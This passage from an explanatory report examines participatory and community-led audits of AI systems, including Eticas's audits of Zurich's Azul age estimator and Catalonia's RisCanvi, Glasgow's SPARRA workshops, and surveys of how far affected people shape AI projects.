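Azul was worse at estimating the age of people with Down's syndrome, though the groups were small. It estimated the ages of two women, 23 and 24, as five and eight, and those two errors account for almost a quarter of the group's total error. Without them, the average error would be about 6.1 years, still higher than in the other group.

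Eticas's figures don't support its further conclusion that Azul tends to make people with Down's syndrome seem older, which could raise their premiums. The reported errors range from −14 to +21 years, but nobody was under 19 and no estimate was above 39, so Azul can't have made anyone seem 21 years too old. The range fits the other figures only if positive errors are underestimates of age, in which case the largest errors might have lowered the price. The findings don't compare prices, and Azul first asks customers to confirm its estimates, which may let them correct a mistake.

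The people with Down's syndrome supplied the evidence, but Eticas doesn't report that they chose the system or the questions. It gives its own reasons for picking Azul, and it interviewed four specialists beforehand, including a data engineer and a prosecutor who works to protect disabled people. This was closer to an expert audit with well-recruited volunteers than to a community-led one. If people with Down's syndrome had set the questions, they might have asked whether insurers would cover them at all.

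The participants also took a risk to provide the evidence. Azul treats a click on a button marked "More Information" as consent to process a customer's face. Eticas reasonably calls this inadequate, especially for people who find complex information hard to follow, but its volunteers had to click the same button. In its later method, Eticas tells auditors to get separate written consent from participants and to explain what they will collect, how long they will keep it and who will see it. Neither of Eticas's accounts mentions a reply from Zurich.

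### Getting evidence from closed systems

Anyone with a webcam could test Azul. Eticas told Computer Weekly that an auditor starts by choosing a system that has an impact and that they can access in some way. This advice is practical, but the most secretive organisations may face the fewest audits as a result.

Affected people can sometimes give auditors access to data. In the European Union, they have a legal right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on them, so a group can request its members' files and pool them. But people with a grievance are more likely to take part. In the earlier example, the benefits office investigated renters twice as often as social tenants. Suppose 30 per cent of the people it investigated send in their files, but only 10 per cent of the others do.

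| | Renters | Social tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated, out of all claimants | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |
| Investigated, out of those who sent files | 96 of 164 (59%) | 48 of 132 (36%) |

The pooled files greatly exaggerate how often the office investigates people, and they make the gap between the groups look smaller than twofold. But in both rows, the odds of investigation, meaning the number investigated divided by the number not investigated, are about 2.5 times as high for renters as for social tenants. A group could therefore use its files to show unequal treatment, provided that being investigated makes renters and social tenants equally keen to take part.

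Eticas had hardly any public data for its audit of RisCanvi, the tool Catalonia uses to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. It worked with Iridia, a group that defends prisoners' rights, which helped design the study, found interviewees and took part in the interviews. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues report that the people RisCanvi affected most directly were the least aware that it existed, while prison staff who entered the data didn't know how it worked and felt unable to contradict it. Auditors therefore couldn't have relied on prisoners to come forward with complaints about it.

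Partners in an audit can have interests of their own. Eticas worked with two groups that speak for workers, the Taxi Project and Observatorio TAS, to audit Uber, Cabify and Bolt, which compete with taxis. They compared fares on 20 routes in Madrid and Málaga, according to Brave New Europe. Eticas' *(Un)Fairness in Mobility* reports that five out of eight trips on key routes showed price-fixing and that fares were higher in poorer areas. Taxi drivers know this market well, but they also stand to gain if a regulator punishes their rivals. Companies with similar costs may also charge similar prices without any agreement. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *Collusion and discriminatory practices by urban transportation platforms*, the Taxi Project was preparing a submission to Spain's competition authority, which would be better placed to judge whether the companies had agreed on prices.

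Who owns the evidence matters most in Eticas's study of whether ride-hailing companies give Roma neighbourhoods worse service. Many settlements have no official records, partly because residents distrust the authorities. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, a Roma organisation, gave Eticas its own data on where the settlements are. The audit depended on this data, but an official who wanted to clear the settlements could use it too. Eticas suggests in its guidance that auditors publish only summaries of such data and make others apply for the rest, and residents might reasonably want a say in who gets it.

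Eticas Foundation's *Latest News* now reports five completed community-led audits. It also says that fewer than twenty independent audits of working AI systems were published across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia in the past decade, so most people there have no expert audit that a community-led one could improve on.

### The Glasgow workbench

A project led by the University of Glasgow is building software that lets people without AI expertise run an audit. It began in May 2024 and has £3.5 million in funding. *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's first workshops, on SPARRA, a system that predicts who in Scotland will need emergency hospital care within a year. The researchers chose 12 of 96 applicants, giving priority to marginalised groups, and paid them £40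 for each two-hour session. Ten returned for the second workshop and nine for the third.

Participants named possible harms fairly easily. They were most concerned that inaccurate scores could delay diagnosis for patients with little access to resources, but they found it much harder to devise a measure. One idea was to check whether these patients had the same average score as everyone else. But if 12 per cent of them will need emergency care, compared with 8 per cent of other patients, an accurate system would give average scores of 12 and 8 per cent and fail the test. A system that gave both groups an average of 10 per cent would pass, even though it underestimated the risk to those with little access to resources.

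A statistician could fix this by comparing each group's predicted admissions with its actual ones. But, like the workshop participants, she would find that SPARRA's data doesn't include income or employment. The participants had asked a question that nobody could answer without collecting more data, and an expert who started from the available data might never have asked it.

The project's 2026 results cover 17 people and a second system, a prototype that analyses children's speech to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their carers. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston, 2026) reports that participants identified effects missing from existing lists of AI harms. According to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), participants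 still struggled with measurement, but step-by-step prompts and examples helped. They also wanted to record benefits and to have a third option besides pass and fail.

The free tool that the project released in February 2026 records benefits, but University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes only a pass or fail grade, based on criteria that each participant sets. The organisation that starts the audit describes the system, invites the participants, collects their findings and decides what to do. O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson (2025), in *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, say they designed the process to avoid participation-washing. The process gives participants much more control over the questions than a survey would. But a benefits office could still invite its most satisfied claimants,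 and ignore the results even if those claimants gave the system failing grades.

A claimants' group could download the tool and start an audit itself. The method covers systems that outsiders can't inspect, so the group could at least test what it can see. It would own the findings, but would know much less about the score than the office does. So far the project has reported on workshops, but not on any organisation changing a system because of an audit.

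### Work for the people already harmed

Critics worry that these audits rely on people who have already suffered from a system to help repair it. A claimant who lost three weeks' money may spend her evenings documenting what happened, while the office gets advice it would otherwise have to buy. Pay is the easiest part to fix. Participants in the three SPARRA workshops were paid £40 a session, for a total of £1,240, which is tiny compared with the project's budget.

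There is good evidence that affected people find faults others miss, but it is narrower than it looks. O'Hara and colleagues cite seven studies for it, and four of those share two authors. None of the audits described here gave a team of experts the same time and money for comparison. Still, outsiders could easily overlook the faults found in the Perspective audit and the chatbot focus groups, and Twitter's users found a problem that the company's own tests had missed.

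If affected people have this knowledge, that is a reason to ask them for it, but not to leave them with the rest of the work. Claimants are needed to suggest that frequent moves might be raising people's scores, and to say whether the office's explanation makes sense. The office's statisticians can check the figures, and keep checking them every year, without asking claimants to prove the effect again.

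## How much participation changes: evidence across projects

Journalists and researchers are more likely to write up an unusual case, such as Amsterdam's, than an ordinary one, so single cases are a poor guide to what usually happens when an AI project involves the people it affects. Two attempts to look across many projects seem to have produced opposite results.

### Two counts that seem to disagree

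In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues examined 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of their authors. They found that most projects only consulted people.

| What the papers reported | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants had a say in the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
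| Researchers went back to the same participants | 18 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's purpose or scope | 8 |
| Participants had a say in the model, such as which facts it used or where its thresholds lay | 8 |
| Community members took part from start to finish | 3 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

None of the projects in the 80 papers offered participants the choice to reject AI, partly because of how the researchers chose the papers. They looked for papers about designing an AI system, and a project whose participants rejected AI early on would have had no system to describe. But some projects could have offered that choice and still ended up with a system.

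Mushkani's 2026 atlas looks much more encouraging. It codes 39 of its 131 projects as community-led, 26 as co-design and 22 as participatory governance, but only six as public consultation. People took part in formulating the problem in 85 projects, in governance in 72 and in evaluation in 57.

Most of the conflict comes from the atlas's entry rule. The atlas includes a project only if public documents describe a way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions, which excludes ordinary user testing. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 projects only consult people and the other 100 share decisions with them. If an atlas includes all of the 100 but only five of the 900, consultation will make up about 5 per cent of its entries, although 90 per cent of the projects only consult. Mushkani therefore warns against reading the atlas as a census.

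The atlas also depends on what Mushkani could find by searching mainly in English and German, and half of its projects are in North America or Europe. Many of the sources are organisations' own websites, and organisations have a reason to describe their projects as community-led. Mushkani gives 98 projects the top grade for evidence and 25 the lowest, and marks 24 as candidates for further review.

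Both counts show that people rarely take part in building the model. In the atlas, they took part in 16 projects at the training stage and nine at the development stage. This matters because building a model involves choices that are not purely technical. While building their models, Allegheny County decided to predict removals from home, and Amsterdam decided which false alarms to count.

Both counts record what people had a chance to influence, but neither includes follow-up on what changed. The atlas has an end date for only 29 projects, so it would be hard to tell from it even which ones lasted.

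### Inside the companies

The atlas concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian projects, so it offers little evidence about the companies that build the most widely used models. When the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed company staff between September 2022 and January 2023, most could list participatory methods they had heard of but few they had used, even though many had agreed to talk because the subject interested them. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, generally experts rather than members of the public.

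Lack of money and support was only part of the explanation. One interviewee's company told them to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Other interviewees said publishing their methods might give away intellectual property or attract bad publicity, so companies had little chance to learn from one another. Participation was also difficult for general-purpose models. One company asked the public to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general and found the results too unfocused to use. Staff got clearer answers when they asked about a particular product.

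Twelve interviews can't represent the industry, and they date from about the time ChatGPT came out. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, have since compared 56 guidance documents with the practice of people who develop AI, surveying 130 of them and interviewing ten. They found that companies involve people mainly for commercial reasons. Customers may benefit from that, since a company has to learn what they need in order to sell to them. But the customer for a fraud score is the benefits office, so the company has little commercial reason to consult claimants.

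The largest developers have also consulted the public more often since 2022, having rarely done so before. Examples include Anthropic's public vote and OpenAI's international survey, but in both exercises the company decided what to do with the answers.

### How projects find people

What a project learns depends on whom it reaches. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, studied recruitment in 37 participatory AI projects and interviewed five researchers. The projects mostly recruited through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups, and tended to recruit people who would use the system or label its data. Many gave too little detail for anyone to repeat what they had done.

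All five interviewees relied heavily on people they already knew. One described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profits but got no collaborations. Another pointed out that a community may remember how the researcher's university treated it. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who run participation in AI projects and found the same dependence on trusted partners. Their interviewees also found it harder to reach people affected by a system than people who use it.

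At the benefits office, this would probably mean hearing from caseworkers and from claimants a local charity already knows. The charity's introduction would help claimants trust the researchers, but it is also one of the filters that can lead to elite capture.

Kim and colleagues report what happened to tools after they were built, which few studies do. Three of their five interviewees had built tools for non-profits that had since stopped using them. In some cases the researchers had moved on, and in others the organisation had changed how it collected data, which made the tool obsolete. The sample can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because it was only five people and the research team already knew them. But none of the reasons they gave related to what participants had said about the design, so funding for maintenance might have helped these organisations more than another workshop.

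Some partners gained other benefits, such as funding, better data or more standing with government. One non-profit decided not to use the algorithm in its daily work but still benefited from the research behind it. A study that counted only working systems would have recorded that project as a failure.

### Participation-washing and unpaid work

Participation-washing means citing a consultation to make a decision look legitimate when the people consulted could not influence it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned that AI developers could repeat a familiar pattern from city planning, in which officials hold a workshop because the approval process requires one and then ignore it.

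Practitioners often reply that a little participation is better than none. One of Delgado's interviewees admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but still thought two hours worth having. That can be right, since a claimant could explain about the addresses in ten minutes, but not if the office later answers every complaint by pointing out that it consulted claimants. Amsterdam's guidelines for civil servants, an example of the legibility trap, came close to this. Publishing what participants asked for alongside what the organisation did would make it much easier to tell a short consultation from a sham.

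Sloane and colleagues also argue that AI already depends on a vast amount of unrecognized participation. Photographers supplied the pictures in ImageNet, a dataset behind much of image recognition, and low-paid online workers labelled them. People also label data when they click on pictures to prove they are human, and drivers using Google Maps supply the movement data it uses to predict traffic. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking for consent, letting people opt out, and paying those who choose to contribute.

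Others doubt that this is participation at all. Birhane and colleagues hold that people participate only if they know they are doing so, and Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, point out that people who supply data this way lack power and agency. Calling it work rather than participation affects the remedy, because workers need pay and bargaining power more than workshops. Lupetti and colleagues describe Dynamo, a website where people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk could organise. In six months, 470 workers registered and discussed 22 ideas, two of which became campaigns. One campaign produced guidelines for academics who hire these workers, covering matters such as fair pay.

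### Limits drawn from history

Besides citing the colonial precedent, Birhane and colleagues also warn that participatory exercises can't stand in for democratic government. Citizens have a right to hold officials to account, whereas people attend a company's workshop by invitation. This is a good reason to leave decisions about, say, police powers to elected bodies. But elected bodies can outvote a minority without answering its objection, as Detroit's did, so officials may still need to hear from that minority separately.

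Participatory projects also risk letting outsiders profit from a community's work. More than 400 people from over 20 countries joined Masakhane, an online community that works on African languages. They voted on meeting agendas, gathered and checked the data themselves, and produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 languages. Because Masakhane shares its results openly, a company can build a product on them without giving the community anything in return.

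In ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in their language, then refused to let companies have it. Their rules require that anything built from the recordings be built by Māori people and benefit them first. The refusal also shuts out well-meaning developers, but the speakers judged control to be more important. They could refuse because they held something companies wanted. A benefits claimant lacks that leverage because the benefits office already has her data.

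Birhane and colleagues add that many benefits of participation, such as confidence and new contacts, come slowly and are hard to measure, so a cost-benefit analysis may make participation look like a waste of money. That is a fair point about those benefits, but anyone can check whether an agency changed its threshold or cancelled a contract. People who argue that participation improves AI systems should accept being judged partly on results like these.

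### Local knowledge and general-purpose models

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far communities can shape a model meant for almost any use. They reviewed several ways developers take outside advice, including Anthropic's vote, projects funded by OpenAI, and "red teaming", in which outside experts look for a model's weaknesses. In nearly all of them, the developer decided what to do with the advice.

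Suresh and colleagues blame this partly on corporate control. Companies answer to shareholders, and a partnership with a community group can expose them to criticism or regulation. But they think a university or government would face a similar problem, because people know most about particular places and a general model isn't designed for any one place. A teacher can say a lot about a tutoring program in her own classroom, but she has much less to go on when asked whether a chatbot should put respect above clear intentions.

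They propose adding two layers on top of the general model. The middle layer covers one field, and organisations such as charities, unions or local governments run it. In healthcare, patient groups could pool recordings of different dialects, use them to improve a shared program that transcribes appointments, and test it for errors that affect their members. The top layer is a specific use. Patients and staff at each clinic would decide whether to use the program in the consulting room at all. Claimants' groups in several cities could maintain one set of tests for benefits chatbots, so that a small group wouldn't have to write its own.

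The plan is sensible but untried. Its three case studies are hypothetical, though the team discussed each with an expert in the field. The middle layer would need funding, and a model adapted for healthcare can still inherit faults from the general one. The ceiling on participation may also be a little higher than Suresh and colleagues suggest, because good examples can supply some of the missing context, as STELA's sample conversations did. But examples can't give participants any control over what the developer does next.

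### Power that nobody can enforce

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue in *Beyond Participatory AI* that advocates of participation have paid too little attention to the legal, economic and political arrangements needed to move power to the people affected. They want laws and institutions that would give "participation teeth", and they suggest exploring other forms of ownership because the companies that own AI systems have far more power than anyone else involved.

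This criticism fits the surveys best. A project leader who picks the participants, meets them once and asks about the interface may be sincere, but the participants still have no way to insist on anything, and better methods wouldn't give them one.

However, recruitment becomes a more serious problem when a panel's decisions are binding. A panel introduced by one charity can point out harms but has no right to decide for other claimants. If organisers choose the panel by lot instead, they lose some of the trust that comes with the charity's introduction. An office could use both methods by taking evidence from the charity's contacts and letting a panel chosen by lot decide how to respond.

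### Two proposals for better practice

*AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) responds directly to the finding that people usually arrive after somebody has decided what a system is for. It proposes a stage before any design work, in which marginalised people talk about their lives and then consider whether AI has any place in them. It sets seven preconditions:

- researchers and participants produce knowledge together and answer to each other for it
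- participants have authority over which questions matter
- the experience of marginalised people is the starting point, not one input among many
- the method can change as participants redirect it
- participants can refuse any part of the process, including AI itself
- the time, place, food and other practical arrangements suit them
- they share control of the process and its results

The researchers tried this in the Netherlands with 13 women and non-binary people of colour, in two groups. Each group met at a community centre for three to four hours a week over four weeks. In the first week, participants described their experiences of healthcare. One mother had taken her crying child to a doctor's surgery without an appointment, and the doctor told her she couldn't just turn up. She went to another doctor, and the child spent two weeks in hospital with a lung virus. In the second week,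 the groups turned such stories into rules for healthcare. One rule was that doctors should listen instead of always prescribing painkillers.

AI came up only in the third week, and participants found it hard to discuss until the session leader described a tool for predicting heart disease. One participant then asked how AI would understand her when a doctor didn't. In the last week, five municipal policy workers joined the groups to draft guidelines on AI in healthcare. Participants instead asked them why the health system was failing people, recorded their answers and asked for their contact details. Some of the policy workers were frustrated by how little participants knew about AI, and the groups produced no guidelines.

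The paper counts this as a result because it exposed how differently the two sides saw the problem. That describes the meeting reasonably well, but if a session that misses its goal still counts as a success, it is unclear what would count as a failure. The session also didn't test the option to refuse AI. Other people were already developing the heart disease tool, and the paper doesn't report that anyone had agreed to stop if participants objected. Still, the remark about the doctor raises the question of whether AI addresses the right problem, and a workshop on the tool's interface might not have prompted it.

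Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* is aimed at companies that already have a product in mind. It says that communities could reject harmful technology in an ideal world, but that its readers don't work under those conditions. It advises companies to decide what participants can change before recruiting anyone, and to tell participants what the company won't act on. Staff should read existing research first, so that people don't have to keep retelling painful experiences. Companies should also decide in advance how to respond if participants identify a clear and direct harm. One option is to withdraw from the project.

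A company that followed the last piece of advice would give participants more influence than most of the 80 projects did, but the guidance is voluntary. It could help with one problem the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees described, that staff don't know how to run a consultation, but it would be little help to the interviewee whose company wanted a different answer.

There is no good evidence yet that either proposal changes outcomes. The guidance reports no trial. The Dutch trial had no comparison group, and the paper presents it as an illustration of the method rather than a test of whether it works. Participants valued the sessions and wanted them to continue, but the paper reports no change to any AI system or policy. To test the effect properly, researchers could recruit 40 public agencies that were each planning to buy an AI system and randomly assign half to hold such sessions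 before writing their requirements. They could then compare what the two groups bought, how many agencies bought nothing, and how many of the systems were still in use two years later. With 40 agencies, they could detect only a large difference, but many advocates of participation expect one.
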